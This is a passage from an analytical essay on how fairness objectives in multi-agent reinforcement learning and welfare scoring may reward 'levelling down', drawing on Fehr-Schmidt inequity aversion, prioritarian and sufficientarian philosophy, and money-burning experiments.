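- The second is the penalty for being behind. For everyone who has more than party i, it adds up how much more, divides by the number of other parties and multiplies by α.
- The third is the penalty for being ahead. It does the same for everyone who has less, and multiplies by β.

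Ross, Kim and Lo (2024) fitted the two-party version to the bargaining choices of language models in *LLM economicus?*, calling α the envy parameter and β the guilt parameter. Dividing by n − 1 keeps the penalties from growing just because the group is larger. The formula is self-centred because party i ignores gaps between two other parties.

Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is at least 0, less than 1 and no greater than α. They think some people enjoy being ahead, which would make β negative, but exclude them because they hardly affect the outcomes of the experiments in the paper.

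At (10, 4), the party with 10 has utility 10 − 6β and the party with 4 has utility 4 − 6α. At (4, 4), both have utility 4.

A planner could use the sum of these utilities as its score. The sum is 14 − 6(α + β) at (10, 4) and 8 at (4, 4), so cutting the better-off party from 10 to 4 raises the score when α + β exceeds 1. The threshold is the same in larger groups if everyone has the same α and β. When the best-off party gains 1, its own penalty grows by β, and the penalties of the n − 1 others grow by α/(n − 1) each, or α in total. The sum therefore changes by 1 − α − β.

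If α + β = 1, the sum of the utilities equals the AI Economist's equality times productivity for every outcome. Both equal the total minus 1/(n − 1) times the sum of the gaps between pairs. A planner trained on equality times productivity is therefore maximising the total utility of agents with that degree of inequity aversion, even though the simulated agents care only about their own coins and labour.

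People may well be past this limit. To fit the results of bargaining experiments, Fehr and Schmidt assume that α is 0 for 30 percent of people, 0.5 for 30 percent, 1 for 30 percent and 4 for 10 percent, which averages 0.85. They assume that β is 0 for 30 percent, 0.25 for 30 percent and 0.6 for 40 percent. In a large population like this, an extra dollar for the richest person lowers the sum of utilities unless that person's β is 0. Fehr and Schmidt use the formula to predict individual behavior, and these shares are rough assumptions. But a designer who took the formula from their paper and added up people's utilities could easily end up with a score that rewards destruction.

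### What an agent will pay to destroy

The reward of a single agent needs a separate test, because the agent chooses its own actions and may have to pay for them. Suppose the party with 4 can pay c to destroy d of the other party's payoff, and the other party stays ahead or ends up level. The party that pays loses c directly. The gap shrinks by d − c, because both payoffs have fallen, so the penalty for being behind shrinks by α(d − c). The payer gains if

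α(d − c) > c, or equivalently d/c > (1 + α)/α.

With α at 1, the agent will give up 1 unit of its own payoff to destroy more than 2 units of the other party's. Giving up 1 to destroy 3 turns (10, 4) into (7, 3) and raises the agent's utility from −2 to −1. A higher α makes the agent willing to give up more for the same destruction. In Fehr and Schmidt's example, a player with an α of 4 would give up a dollar to reduce the other player's payoff by 1.25 dollars. They put no upper limit on α, but however large it is, an agent that is behind never chooses destruction in which it loses as much as the other party.

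The penalty for being behind is averaged over all the other agents, so in a larger group, bringing down one of them reduces it less. An agent that is behind everybody gains from destruction only if d/c exceeds (n − 1)(1 + α)/α, which matches the condition Fehr and Schmidt derive for a single player who punishes free riders in a group. The last two columns of the table show how much of the target's payoff the agent must be able to destroy for each unit of its own payoff it gives up.

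| α | Share of people, as Fehr and Schmidt assume | Two parties | Four parties, payer behind the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | never pays | never pays |
| 0.5 | 30% | more than 3 | more than 9 |
| 1 | 30% | more than 2 | more than 6 |
| 4 | 10% | more than 1.25 | more than 3.75 |

Fehr and Schmidt based these values of α on the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or rejects. Rejection leaves both with nothing. A second player who rejects an offer of (10, 4) is in effect paying 4 to destroy the other player's 10, a ratio of 2.5. At that ratio, the formula predicts that players with an α of 1 or 4 will reject and the others will accept. Those who reject prefer an outcome that leaves both players with less money, much as Parfit's universal blindness is worse for both Anna and Ben.

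The condition that the other party stays ahead matters because destruction beyond that point puts the agent causing it ahead, where the β penalty applies. Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with an α of 5 and a β of 0.05, which makes the penalty for being ahead a hundredth of the penalty for being behind by the same amount. In their games, a fine takes 1 from the agent that uses it and 50 from the target. If the agent with 4 uses it in the two-party case, the outcome goes from (10, 4) to (−40, 3). The fine is far larger than needed to close the gap and leaves that agent 43 ahead, yet under these weights its utility rises from −26 to 0.85. The formula therefore gives an agent that is behind almost no reason to stop when the two are equal.

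### Burning one's own payoff

An agent that is ahead can also level down by destroying some of what it has. Destroying 1 unit reduces its holdings by 1 and its penalty for being ahead by β, so it gains only if β exceeds 1. With β at 1.2, the agent with 10 has a utility of 2.8 at (10, 4) and 4 at (4, 4), so it gains by destroying 6 units.

Fehr and Schmidt exclude this case as implausible, because a player with a β of 1 would be prepared to throw away a dollar just to reduce its advantage. Their reason is about how people behave, so it doesn't protect the designer of a training algorithm, where someone can still set β to 2.

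Giving differs from burning because it raises the other party's payoff as well as lowering the giver's. If the party with 10 gives away 1, it loses 1 and the gap shrinks by 2, so it gains whenever β exceeds 0.5. An agent with a β between 0.5 and 1 will share its payoff but won't burn it. With β at 0.6, the party with 10 has a utility of 6.4 if it does nothing, 7 if it gives away 3 to reach (7, 7), and 4 if it burns 6 to reach (4, 4).

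### Planners and agents can disagree

A planner's score can reward levelling down even when no agent's reward does. Suppose each agent cares only about its own payoff, and the planner's score is the mean payoff minus the variance. Reducing the first agent's payoff so that the outcome changes from (10, 4) to (4, 4) raises the score from −2 to 4, although neither agent gains.

Conversely, an agent may destroy another's reward even when doing so lowers the planner's score. Let both agents have an α of 0.5 and a β of 0.25, and let the planner's score be the sum of their utilities. Since α + β is below 1, the planner's score passes the test: (10, 4) scores 9.5 and (4, 4) scores 8. But if the agent with 4 can give up 1 to destroy 4 of the other's reward, it will, because its own utility rises from 1 to 1.5. The outcome is then (6, 3), and the planner's score falls from 9.5 to 6.75, which a designer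 who had checked only that score would not have expected.

Inequity aversion also changes which outcomes count as worse for everybody. In *Monotonicity and the Pareto principle*, Amiel and Cowell (1993) show that monotonicity in incomes neither implies the Pareto principle nor follows from it, unless individuals are indifferent to how income is distributed. For example, (10, 4) dominates (4, 4) in extrinsic reward. But with α at 1, destroying 6 of the better-off party's 10 raises the worse-off party's subjective reward from −2 to 4. If β is above 1, the better-off party's subjective reward also rises, and the destruction counts as a Pareto improvement.

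Anyone checking a trained agent for levelling down has to look at extrinsic rewards, because subjective rewards would show the destruction as a benefit to at least one party.

### When there is nothing to destroy with

A failed test means that destruction would raise the score. It can't show whether the environment allows any destructive action, or whether an agent will learn to take one.

The AI Economist's planner cannot destroy coins directly, because it chooses only the tax rate in each of seven income brackets, and the simulation returns all the revenue to the agents in equal shares. Suppose a designer raised the weight on the Gini above N/(N − 1), so that destroying coins would raise the score. At (10, 4), a 100 percent tax would still produce (7, 7) if nobody worked less, and (7, 7) scores higher than (4, 4) on every objective considered here. An objective that would reward destruction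 rewards a transfer more, provided the transfer is possible and few coins are lost in making it.

The planner can still reduce the total indirectly, by taxing agents so heavily that they stop working. When a tax makes the richest agent earn less, the equality-times-productivity score counts only the effects on the other agents, which can be large. Zheng and colleagues found that when the tax rate on the second-highest bracket rose, the most skilled agent bought less wood and stone, prices and trade fell, and the two least skilled agents earned less, although their own incomes were too low for that bracket. Their losses lower the score, so the planner has a reason to hold the rate down even though the score gives no weight to the richest agent's own loss.

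The fining beam in Hughes and colleagues' games gives agents a direct way to destroy reward. But a learning algorithm can reinforce only what an agent has tried, so an agent that rarely fires the beam while it is behind has little chance to learn that firing increases the reward it is trained on. Firing would increase that reward when d/c > (1 + α)/α, but finding out whether agents learn to fire requires training them.

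## Whether priority and sufficiency remove the incentive

Prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more the lower its recipient's level. To score outcomes this way, a designer can apply a function f to each party's level and add up the results. f must be increasing, so that a gain always adds something, and concave, so that each further unit adds less than the one before. The square root meets both conditions, since a 3-unit gain from 1 to 4 adds 1 to the score, and it takes a 5-unit gain, from 4 to 9, to add another 1.

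With square roots, (10, 4) scores 3.16 + 2 = 5.16 and (4, 4) scores 4, so destroying 6 of the better-off party's 10 lowers the score. The same holds at any levels and with any increasing f, however concave. Each term depends only on its own party's level, so if some parties lose and nobody gains, the losers' terms fall, the other terms stay the same, and the sum falls. By contrast, a penalty on the Gini is safe only up to a certain weight, and a penalty on the variance is never safe for every possible outcome.

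The proof doesn't use concavity. If f is a straight line, the score is the total, which also falls when somebody destroys something. Concavity matters for transfers. Moving 3 units from the better-off party to the other leaves the total at 14 but raises the sum of square roots from 5.16 to 5.29.

Parfit gives the same argument in words. If an act is better for some people and worse for nobody, only that act gives anyone a benefit, so it must give the greater sum of weighted benefits. Priority therefore can't conflict with what he calls the Principle of Personal Good, at least when outcomes are certain.

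Priority also seems to meet the stricter requirement that levelling down shouldn't be better in any way. When the score was the total minus half the gap, the equality term rose by 30 when Anna lost her sight. In a sum of square roots, Anna's term falls from 9.49 to 5.48 and Ben's stays at 5.48, so no term rises.

### The worst-off first

Maximin scores an outcome by its lowest level, which is 4 at both (10, 4) and (4, 4), so it neither rewards nor penalises the destruction. Leximin also compares the lowest levels first, but when they tie it compares the next lowest. Since 10 is more than 4, leximin ranks (10, 4) higher.

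Although leximin penalises pure destruction, it lets the smallest gain to the worst-off outweigh any loss to others. It ranks (4.01, 4.01) above (10, 4), so destroying almost 6 units counts as an improvement under leximin if it gives the worse-off party 0.01. Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Vallentyne, in *On the possibility of non-aggregative priority for the worst off*, assume that it is implausible to give the worse-off either such absolute priority or no priority at all. One of the views they place in between adds up benefits, giving them gradually less weight the better off the recipient is, as a sum of square roots does.

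*Equality, Priority, and Compassion* (Crisp, 2003) gives an example of what absolute priority can require. One person has a welfare level of 8.9 and is in serious pain, a thousand others are at 9.1 and in pain almost as serious, and another thousand are at 100. We can give the worst-off person a chocolate, which raises her to 9, or raise the thousand in pain to 100. Absolute priority requires us to give the chocolate, which Crisp suggests is "almost as absurd as leveling down."

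Leximin also cannot be implemented exactly as a reward when levels vary continuously, because a reward is a single number and no single number can reproduce leximin's ranking in that case. A designer can approximate it with a very steep concave function, but a closer approximation permits more waste for a small gain at the bottom.

### How much waste priority accepts

A sum of square roots can also rise despite a lot of waste. Suppose the outcome changes from (100, 1) to (64, 9). The better-off party loses 36 units, the worse-off party gains 8, and the other 28 disappear. The score stays at 11, because 10 + 1 = 8 + 3. If the worse-off party gained slightly more than 8, the score would rise.

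The choice of function determines how large a loss to the better-off party a gain to the worse-off party can outweigh. Rabinowicz (2001), in *Prioritarianism and Uncertainty*, mentions roots and logarithms as examples of functions that could convert how good an outcome is for a person into what it contributes to overall value. For small changes at (100, 1), a unit to the worse-off party counts as much as 10 units to the better-off party under square roots, and as much as 100 under logarithms. If the worse-off party again rises to 9, the sum of logarithms is unchanged if the better-off party drops to 11.1. The better-off party then gives up about 89 units, of which about 81 are lost.

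None of this is levelling down, because the worse-off party gains. Priority also avoids the sudden jump that made conditional egalitarianism unconvincing when Anna fell to 30 and Ben gained 1. With square roots, (90, 30) scores 14.96 and (30, 31) scores 11.04, so Ben's extra unit offsets very little of Anna's loss. Ben would have to rise to 90 to keep the score unchanged.

Still, an agent with a steeply concave objective may do a lot of damage to produce a modest benefit. Someone who objects to levelling down because it is wasteful has a reason to object to this too, but someone who objects only because nobody gains does not.

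### Levels that already contain envy

The proof assumes that each party's level depends only on what that party has. This assumption fails if a designer uses subjective rewards that already include a penalty for being behind.

Under the Fehr-Schmidt formula with α at 0.5 and β at 0.25, the better-off party's subjective reward at (10, 4) is 8.5 and the other's is 1. At (4, 4), both are 4. Destroying the better-off party's extra 6 units therefore lowers the plain sum from 9.5 to 8 but raises the sum of square roots from 3.92 to 4, so taking square roots turns a penalty for destruction into a reward. Concavity gives the most weight to the party with the lowest subjective reward, and here that reward is low mainly because of the envy penalty. The problem is worse under maximin, because the lowest subjective reward rises from 1 to 4.

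The philosophical version of priority has the same weak point. If being worse off than others is in itself bad for a person, apart from any effects, then levelling down improves Ben's life in one respect, and prioritarians must count that improvement. Parfit's defence of priority therefore depends on his claim that this account of well-being is mistaken, which he makes about people living on opposite sides of an Atlantic that no one has crossed.

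A designer can avoid the problem by applying f to extrinsic rewards only. This also has a practical advantage, because subjective rewards can be negative even when extrinsic rewards are positive. With α at 1, the worse-off party's subjective reward at (10, 4) is −2, which has no real square root or logarithm.

### When nobody knows who is badly off

Giving priority to the worse-off can mean choosing an act that looks worse for everybody in advance. In what Parfit calls Case Two, Tom and Ted are strangers to us. One is very badly off and the other very well off, and as far as we know, each is equally likely to be the badly off one. Act X would raise whoever is badly off from 10 to 20, while Act Y would raise whoever is well off from 80 to 91. We can't ask them before choosing.

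| | If Tom is badly off | If Ted is badly off | Expected level of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Tom 20, Ted 80 | Tom 80, Ted 20 | 50 |
| Y | Tom 10, Ted 91 | Tom 91, Ted 10 | 50.5 |

Each man's expected outcome is slightly better under Y. But priority ranks X higher, because the sum of square roots is 13.42 under X and 12.70 under Y, whichever man is badly off.

Rabinowicz was the first to point out this conflict, which he found through a theorem by John Broome. The theorem assumes that what is better for each person and what is better overall both follow the rules of expected utility. It also assumes the Principle of Personal Good, which says that a prospect is better overall if it is better for some people and worse for none. From these assumptions, Broome derived that overall utility is a sum of individual utilities, which looks very much like utilitarianism. Rabinowicz advises prioritarians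 to keep the Principle of Personal Good for outcomes and reject it for uncertain prospects. On his reading, priority weights belong to morality and not to prudence, so a prospect can be morally better even though it is prudentially worse for everyone.

This isn't levelling down, because whoever turns out to be badly off under X is 10 better off than under Y. An act that harmed someone and helped no one in every possible state would lower the sum of square roots in every state, so it would also lower the expected sum. Priority can favor a prospect that is worse for everyone in advance only if it might turn out better for someone.

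Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve object that priority does not account for the difference between one life and several. *Prioritarianism* (Weber 2014) describes their example of a healthy young adult who will soon develop either a very severe impairment or a slight one, with equal probability. Without treatment, the severe condition would leave her bedridden, and the slight one would make it hard to walk more than two kilometres. She can have a treatment for one condition or the other, but not both, and she is indifferent between them. Otsuka and Voorhoeve think a stranger choosing for her should be indifferent too. But if half of a group will develop the severe condition and half the slight one, they think the stranger should treat the severe cases. Priority favors treating the severe condition in both cases, so they conclude that it fails to respect the separateness of persons.

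Parfit replies by comparing Case Two with a case that involves only Tom, who is equally likely to be at 10 or at 80. If we choose Y and Tom ends up badly off, he can make the same complaint in both cases, and we can give the same answer, that Y offered him the greater expected benefit. Otsuka rejects that answer when Ted is involved, and Parfit sees no reason why it should be a good one when Ted is unaffected. He adds that when we choose for someone whose preferences we don't know, it is plausible that we should avoid some risks that person could rationally have taken. If the person can tell us what they want, prioritarians can respect the choice.

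Parfit also answers a second pair of cases. Jack can live to 70 for certain, or doctors can gamble on a treatment that will let him live to either 90 or 60. Otsuka and Voorhoeve think the gamble may be right if it affects only Jack, but wrong if Jack bears the risk of living only to 60 while Jill gets the chance of living to 90. Parfit compares their life expectancies. If Jill will live to 70 whatever happens, Jack's own gamble gives him an expectancy of 75 and leaves hers at 70. If Jill gets the possible gain, Jack's expectancy is 65 and hers is 80. The sum is 145 in both cases, but in the second a larger share goes to the person who expects to live longer. A prioritarian who cares about people's prospects as well as outcomes therefore has a weaker reason to take that gamble.

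This seems a good answer to the second pair of cases. The first pair depends more on intuition, and Weber reports a reply by O'Neill that doesn't try to change that intuition. According to the reply, the young woman's indifference shows how valuable the treatments are to her, but it doesn't follow that they are equally valuable from an impartial point of view.

Otsuka and Voorhoeve also suggest testing priority in a world where inequality is impossible, to check that its appeal doesn't come from a concern about gaps between people. Parfit compares two such worlds. In one, fifteen people each suffer a hundred years of agony, and in the other, a billion people each suffer for a minute. The second world contains more suffering in total, but he thinks the first is clearly worse. Priority can explain this judgment, but equality can't, because everyone within each world is equally badly off.

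For a designer, Case Two raises the question of whether to average before or after taking square roots. Neither order rewards an act that makes some agents worse off and none better off, but the two orders rank X and Y differently. *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* computes its group scores from each agent's expected return, so it averages first. Averaging first in Case Two gives 14.14 for X and 14.21 for Y, which reverses the ranking. But it also treats a coin toss between (100, 0) and (0, 100) as equal to a certain (50, 50), even though one agent ends up with nothing on every toss.

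### Persson's argument that priority levels down too

Ingmar Persson argues that prioritarians are no safer from the levelling-down objection than egalitarians. Levelling down reduces the sum of benefits, but the benefits it removes are those that put some people ahead of others, which have the least moral value, so the average moral value of the remaining benefits rises. If a rise in average value makes an outcome better in one way, prioritarianism also implies that levelling down is better in one way.

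The arithmetic is right. At (10, 4), a sum of 5.16 over 14 units is 0.37 per unit, and at (4, 4), a sum of 4 over 8 units is 0.5. Weber answers that prioritarians don't care about the average for its own sake. Levelling down might also raise people's average height, or the percentage who like scrambled eggs, and that wouldn't be a problem for prioritarians either. According to Porter (2011), in *Prioritarianism and the Levelling Down Objection*, Persson's argument depends on the claim that anyone indifferent to changes in the average value of benefits must also be indifferent to changes in overall value. In the example, the average rises while the overall value falls from 5.16 to 4, and it is hard to see why someone who ignores the first change must ignore the second.

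Persson's argument does identify a mistake a designer could make. Dividing a prioritarian score by the total reward, perhaps to compare games of different sizes, would produce an objective that rewards destruction.

Campbell Brown reaches a similar conclusion from an account of what "better in one respect" means. Roughly, one outcome is better than another in some respect if it would be better overall were they to differ only in that respect. (7, 7) and (10, 4) both total 14, but a prioritarian objective scores (7, 7) higher, so greater equality is enough to make it better. On Brown's account, prioritarians must therefore accept that (4, 4) is better than (10, 4) in respect of equality.

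One can even rewrite the score to show this. For two parties, the sum of square roots equals twice the square root of the product of the mean and an equality factor. That factor is 0.95 at (10, 4) and 1 at (4, 4), so the destruction raises the factor. Weber replies that equality has no final value for prioritarians, even if the score can be written this way. This reply is a convincing defence of the philosophical view, but it means that one can't tell from the score alone whether its designer valued equality. Under either description, an agent trained on the score gets less reward with the destruction than without it.

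Weber also looks for a way in which levelling down could be better in prioritarian terms, and finds one if priority is loosely defined. Suppose we multiply a person's whole gain or loss by a weight that depends on the level at which they started, and let the weight be one divided by the square of that level. Levelling down can then happen in two approved steps:

- From (10, 4, 4) to (4, 3, 10), the third party's gain of 6 counts for 0.375. The losses to the first and second parties count for 0.06 and 0.0625.
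- From (4, 3, 10) to (4, 4, 4), the second party's gain of 1 counts for 0.11, and the third party's loss of 6 counts for 0.06.

Each step looks like an improvement, but together they take 6 from the first party and leave the others where they began. The error is giving a whole gain the weight of its first unit. On the reading that Weber says most people favor, the weight declines with each unit as the person's level rises. The score is then the sum of a concave function of each person's level, and it falls at both steps.

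A programmer could easily make this mistake by rewarding an agent after every action for weighted gains, with the weights set by the levels before the action. Rewarding the change in the sum of f instead would remove the loophole, because the rewards over any sequence of actions would add up to the final sum minus the initial sum.

Persson's other objection concerns populations whose size can change. If the score is the sum of the square roots of each person's welfare, one person at 100 scores 10, while a hundred people at 1 score 100. Spreading the same welfare over more people keeps raising the score, and in this example the score would rise even if three quarters of the welfare were lost in the process. *The welfare diffusion objection to prioritarianism* replies that this assumes prioritarians compare populations by sums, when they might use averages instead. If the number of parties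 is fixed, as in most training environments, sums and averages rank outcomes in the same order.

In *Against Equality and Priority*, Huemer (2012) agrees that priority escapes the levelling-down objection but rejects priority for another reason. He compares a world of a million people at welfare level 101 with one where the same people are at 102 and another million are at 1, with lives barely worth living. He thinks the second world is better, since it is worse for nobody. In a third world, all two million people are at 50. The first world has a higher total and average than the third, and no more inequality, so Huemer's principles rank it higher. It follows that the second world is also better than the third, although its total is only 3 percent higher.

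A prioritarian who adds square roots will deny that a million people at 101 is better than two million at 50, and one who averages them will deny that adding people at 1 was an improvement. Both responses are uncomfortable. However, Huemer's argument is about whether the worse-off deserve any extra weight, and it doesn't give anyone a reason to destroy anything.

### Compassion up to a threshold

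In 1987, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that economic equality doesn't matter in itself and what matters is that everyone has enough. Temkin objects that most of Frankfurt's arguments attack a straw man, because egalitarians readily grant that economic inequality as such isn't what matters. Crisp applies Frankfurt's idea to well-being instead of money, so Temkin's objection doesn't apply to Crisp's version.

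Crisp shares the intuition behind the levelling-down objection. He proposes that, leaving aside desert and changes in population, a feature of an outcome that leaves somebody worse off can't count in the outcome's favor unless somebody else may gain. He also suspects that the belief in relative fairness grew out of envy, which involves wanting the envied person to lose what they have. He suggests that people came, through sympathy, to resent anyone doing better than anyone else. Temkin finds this implausible, because sympathy doesn't usually lead us to adopt other people's attitudes if we think they are unreasonable attitudes to have.

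Crisp objects that priority can let small benefits to many well-off people outweigh large benefits to a few badly-off people. Suppose ten people are at level 1 and 15,000 are at 98. We can either raise the ten to 51 or give each of the 15,000 an excellent chocolate, which raises them to 99. If the weights fall steadily from 100 for the first unit to 1 for the last, helping the ten is worth 37,750 and the chocolates are worth 45,000. Changing the function doesn't solve the problem. If we add up the square roots of people's levels instead, the chocolates outweigh helping the ten once there are about 1,220 people at 98.

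Prioritarians could make numbers count for less among the well-off. Crisp argues against this with his Beverly Hills case, in which either ten rich people or ten thousand super-rich people can have fine wine. He says it would be absurd to favor the ten so strongly that the number of super-rich people stops counting. He concludes that once people are well enough off, being worse off than others gives them no priority.

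Crisp bases his alternative, the Compassion Principle, on what an impartial and compassionate spectator would choose. Compassion stops at a threshold, which he places where a being can live a sufficiently good life. Below the threshold, benefits matter more the worse off the recipients are, the more recipients there are and the larger the benefits. Non-trivial benefits below the threshold have absolute priority over any benefits above it. Above the threshold nobody has priority, and Crisp suggests that maximising the total is a plausible rule.

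If the total counts above the threshold, the Compassion Principle penalises levelling down. But it gives absolute priority to people below the threshold, so it allows almost unlimited losses to those above whenever someone below gains a little. With the threshold at 25, Crisp accepts that raising one person from 22 to 24 would be better than raising any number of people from 26 to 100. Widerquist (2010) argues in *How the Sufficiency Minimum Becomes a Social Maximum* that rare diseases and hard-to-prevent accidents will always leave somebody below the threshold, so society would have to keep spending on harder and harder cases until nobody had anything above it. The result would look much like levelling down, except that each sacrifice would do somebody some good.

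In *Sufficiency or Priority?*, Benbaji states the basic idea more cautiously, giving a person below the threshold at least some priority over a person above it. A large but finite weight would satisfy this and avoid Widerquist's result, at least when the remaining cases would take enough resources to help.

Critics have also questioned why distribution should stop mattering at the threshold. Paula Casal objects that even if everyone has enough, some divisions of what is left over may be better than others. In Temkin's example, both fortunate daughters are far above any reasonable threshold, so on Crisp's view there is no reason to let Becky find the $20 instead of Andrea.

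Temkin argues that fairness and compassion are different concerns. In one of his examples, John is miserable because a falling branch hit him on a walk, and in another he is just as miserable because he knowingly made a foolish choice. Temkin feels compassion in both cases but sees a stronger reason to help after the accident, and he attributes the difference to fairness. He also doubts that people who agree with Crisp about the wine have rejected equality. They may be thinking of film stars who differ in money but hardly in well-being. Crisp's verdict is also consistent with some measures of inequality, because if both groups are far above the median, a gift to either adds equally to the total distance from it.

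Crisp (2003), in *Egalitarianism and Compassion*, answers that Temkin treats the Beverly Hills case as if it happened in our world, when the example is meant to isolate the relevant factors. That is a fair rule for thought experiments, but it doesn't answer the case of the two daughters, because Temkin still favors Becky in a version where they are the best-off people alive.

### Scoring a threshold

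A designer who wants everyone to have enough can score this in several ways. The simplest is to count the parties who have enough. If enough is 4, the count is 2 at both (10, 4) and (4, 4), so destroying the better-off party's surplus doesn't change the score. If enough is 5, the same destruction pushes the better-off party below the threshold and lowers the score from 1 to 0.

Scoring by the number of parties who have enough is bad for those far below the threshold. If two parties have 3 and 1 and there is one unit to give away, only the party with 3 can reach the threshold, so only a gift to that party raises the score. The score even rewards taking a unit from the party with 1 and giving it to the party with 3, since (4, 0) has one more party with enough than (3, 1). It also does not penalize levelling down among the poor, since cutting (3, 1) to (1, 1) leaves the headcount at 0.

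Adding up how far each party falls short avoids some of this. The total shortfall rises from 4 to 6 when (3, 1) becomes (1, 1), so a score that subtracts it penalises the destruction. But the total is 4 for both (3, 1) and (4, 0), so the score doesn't change when a unit is taken from the worse-off party and given to the better-off one. Squaring each shortfall before adding would fix that, because the same transfer would raise the sum from 10 to 16.

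Shortfall scores ignore anything above the threshold, so they give an agent no reason to leave a surplus alone. In Take apples, a player trained only to keep both players at 4 or more would neither gain nor lose by removing the other's extra apples. If removing them had some slight advantage for the player, the threshold would give it no reason not to. The designer can give the agent a reason to leave the surplus alone by training it to maximise the total with the threshold as a constraint, much as some designers of classifiers require a minimum rate for every group.

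Another solution is to give units above the threshold a small positive weight. If each unit up to 4 counts for 1 and each unit above it for 0.1, (10, 4) scores 8.6 and (4, 4) scores 8. This function is increasing and concave, so the sum is also a prioritarian score and the proof for square roots applies to it. The weight also determines how much can be wasted without lowering the score. Going from (100, 1) to (70, 4) leaves the score at 14.6, although 27 of the 30 units taken from the better-off party are lost. With a weight of 0.01, that party could lose ten times as much for each unit gained below the threshold, which is close to Widerquist's problem.

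All of these scores need a fixed threshold. Some measures of poverty draw the line at 60 percent of the median. At (10, 4), the median is 7, the midpoint between the two parties, so the line is 4.2 and the second party falls below it. If the first party drops to 4, the line falls to 2.4 and nobody is below it. A designer who wanted only to lift people out of poverty would then be rewarding the first party's loss, because a relative threshold depends on how much others have.

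The table gives each objective's score before and after the destruction of 6 units. A score that tolerates levelling down stays the same.

| Objective | (10, 4) | (4, 4) | Levelling down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean minus variance | −2 | 4 | rewards it |
| Sum of square roots | 5.16 | 4 | penalises it |
| Sum of square roots, divided by the total | 0.37 | 0.5 | rewards it |
| Sum of square roots of subjective rewards (α 0.5, β 0.25) | 3.92 | 4 | rewards it |
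| Maximin | 4 | 4 | tolerates it |
| Leximin | 4, then 10 | 4, then 4 | penalises it |
| Number with at least 4 | 2 | 2 | tolerates it unless someone drops below the line |
| Number with at least 60 percent of the median | 1 | 2 | rewards it |
| Minus the summed shortfall from 4 | 0 | 0 | tolerates it above the line, penalises it below |
| Units up to 4 at full weight, the rest at 0.1 | 8.6 | 8 | penalises it |

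## Experiments in which people destroy what others have

Designers who penalise an agent for having less than others use a formula that Fehr and Schmidt built to explain how people behave. Much of the evidence for this penalty, known as the envy term, comes from the ultimatum game, where rejecting a low offer closes the gap between the players but also punishes the proposer for being stingy. Other experiments remove the reason to punish by letting people destroy the money of a stranger who has done nothing to them.

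Even then, people may have different reasons for destroying what others have. They may envy those who have more than they do, or they may dislike inequality impartially, including gaps between strangers. Some may also want to take away a gain because its owner didn't deserve it, even if the owner is no richer than anyone else. The formula's weight α represents only envy.

### Burning money in the laboratory

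In *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others’ Incomes?*, Zizzo and Oswald (2001) put 116 people, mostly students, at computers in groups of four. The players began with ten rounds of betting. In each round, two of them received 130 units of an experimental currency and the other two received 100. The favored pair later got a gift of 500 more. Everyone knew that the experimenters had favored the two players whose surnames came first in the alphabet. After the betting and the gift, the favored players had about £11 on average and the others about £6.

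Each player could then anonymously destroy other players' money. Depending on the session, destroying one unit cost the player 0.02, 0.05, 0.1 or 0.25 of a unit, and nobody could gain money by doing it. Even so, 62.5 percent of the players paid to destroy others' money, and the average player lost 48.7 percent of their earnings. When the experimenters explained the rules aloud, slightly fewer players destroyed money, but the average amount destroyed rose, so confusion probably explains little of the result.

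Fehr and Schmidt's figures imply that far fewer people should burn others' money as the price rises. At a price of 0.1, each unit a player spends destroys 10 of someone else's, and 70 percent of players who are behind all three others should burn. At 0.25, each unit destroys only 4, and the share should drop to 10 percent. Zizzo and Oswald found no correlation between the price and whether people burned. At the highest price, the average amount burned did fall, from 940 units to 525, but players still gave up almost 15 percent of their own earnings.

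Envy also does not explain who burned money. Players with more money burned about as much as players with less, although the richest player in a group has nobody to envy. One favored player expected to lose money to the others and wrote in a questionnaire, "So I fried them first (1000 each!)." Players without gifts, by contrast, burned other players' gifts much more than their betting winnings, which suggests that they cared about whether the money was deserved. But this evidence is indirect, because the richest players had nearly always received gifts.

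The working paper *Fear the evil eye* reduces the problem of retaliation. After everyone has decided, the computer picks one player at random and carries out only that player's decisions. A player whose choices take effect can't lose anything to the others, so there is no reason to burn their money first. Almost half of the players still burned, and they destroyed about 23 percent of the other players' earnings. That is less than half the destruction in the first experiment, where each player could lose money to three others at once, so the share of people who burned is the better comparison.

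### Incomes set by chance

Favoring some players by name may itself provoke people. In *Egalitarian motives in humans* (2007), Dawes, Fowler and colleagues had a computer draw everyone's income at random. They placed 120 students in groups of four for five rounds and reshuffled the groups each round so nobody met the same person twice. After seeing all four incomes, a player could spend one unit to lower someone's income by three units or raise it by three. The option to give matters because people who can only destroy may assume that the experimenter wants them to.

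Over the five rounds, 68 percent of players cut somebody's income at least once, and 74 percent raised somebody's. Players with above-average incomes received 71 percent of the cuts. A player lost about three quarters of a unit for each unit by which their income exceeded the average of the rest of the group. The cuts didn't become rarer as players gained experience, and players whose own income others had just cut didn't make more cuts.

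A cut to someone richer was levelling down, because the target lost 3, the player who paid lost 1 and nobody gained. It also couldn't deter anyone, since the target hadn't done anything and would never meet the payer again. That leaves envy and an impartial dislike of inequality as the most likely motives, and the two predict different behavior from the poorest player.

Suppose the four incomes are 10, 16, 18 and 24. The poorest player pays 1 to take 3 from the richest, which leaves 9, 16, 18 and 21. The poorest player's gaps to the others change from 6, 8 and 14 to 7, 9 and 12. They still total 28, because the smaller gap to the richest player is offset by larger gaps to the two in the middle. Under the Fehr-Schmidt formula, the penalty for being behind therefore stays the same, and the player has lost 1. This holds for any α, so the formula predicts that the poorest player in such a group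 never pays for a cut.

In the experiment, the poorest players spent almost twice as much on cuts as the richest players. An impartial dislike of inequality could explain this, because the gaps between all pairs in the example shrink from 44 to 38. Envy directed mainly at whoever has the most could also explain it.

Dawes and colleagues also asked the students how they would feel about meeting someone who had received 37 when they had received 23. Three quarters said they would be at least somewhat annoyed, and 52 percent said they would feel some anger, even though the income depended only on luck. The students who reported these feelings spent 26 percent more on cutting high incomes than the others did. They also spent 70 percent more on raising low ones, which envy alone would not easily explain. Not all the cuts were egalitarian, since about 12 percent of the time players with below-average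 incomes cut the incomes of others who were also below average.

These motives are hard to separate from punishment even across experiments. Johnson et al. (2009) had people play one game that measured their preference for equal incomes and another in which they could punish those who contributed nothing to a common fund. The people who cared most about equality were also the most willing to punish. People may therefore fine free-riders partly to reduce inequality, since someone who doesn't contribute usually ends up with more than those who do.

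### Children and the spare eraser

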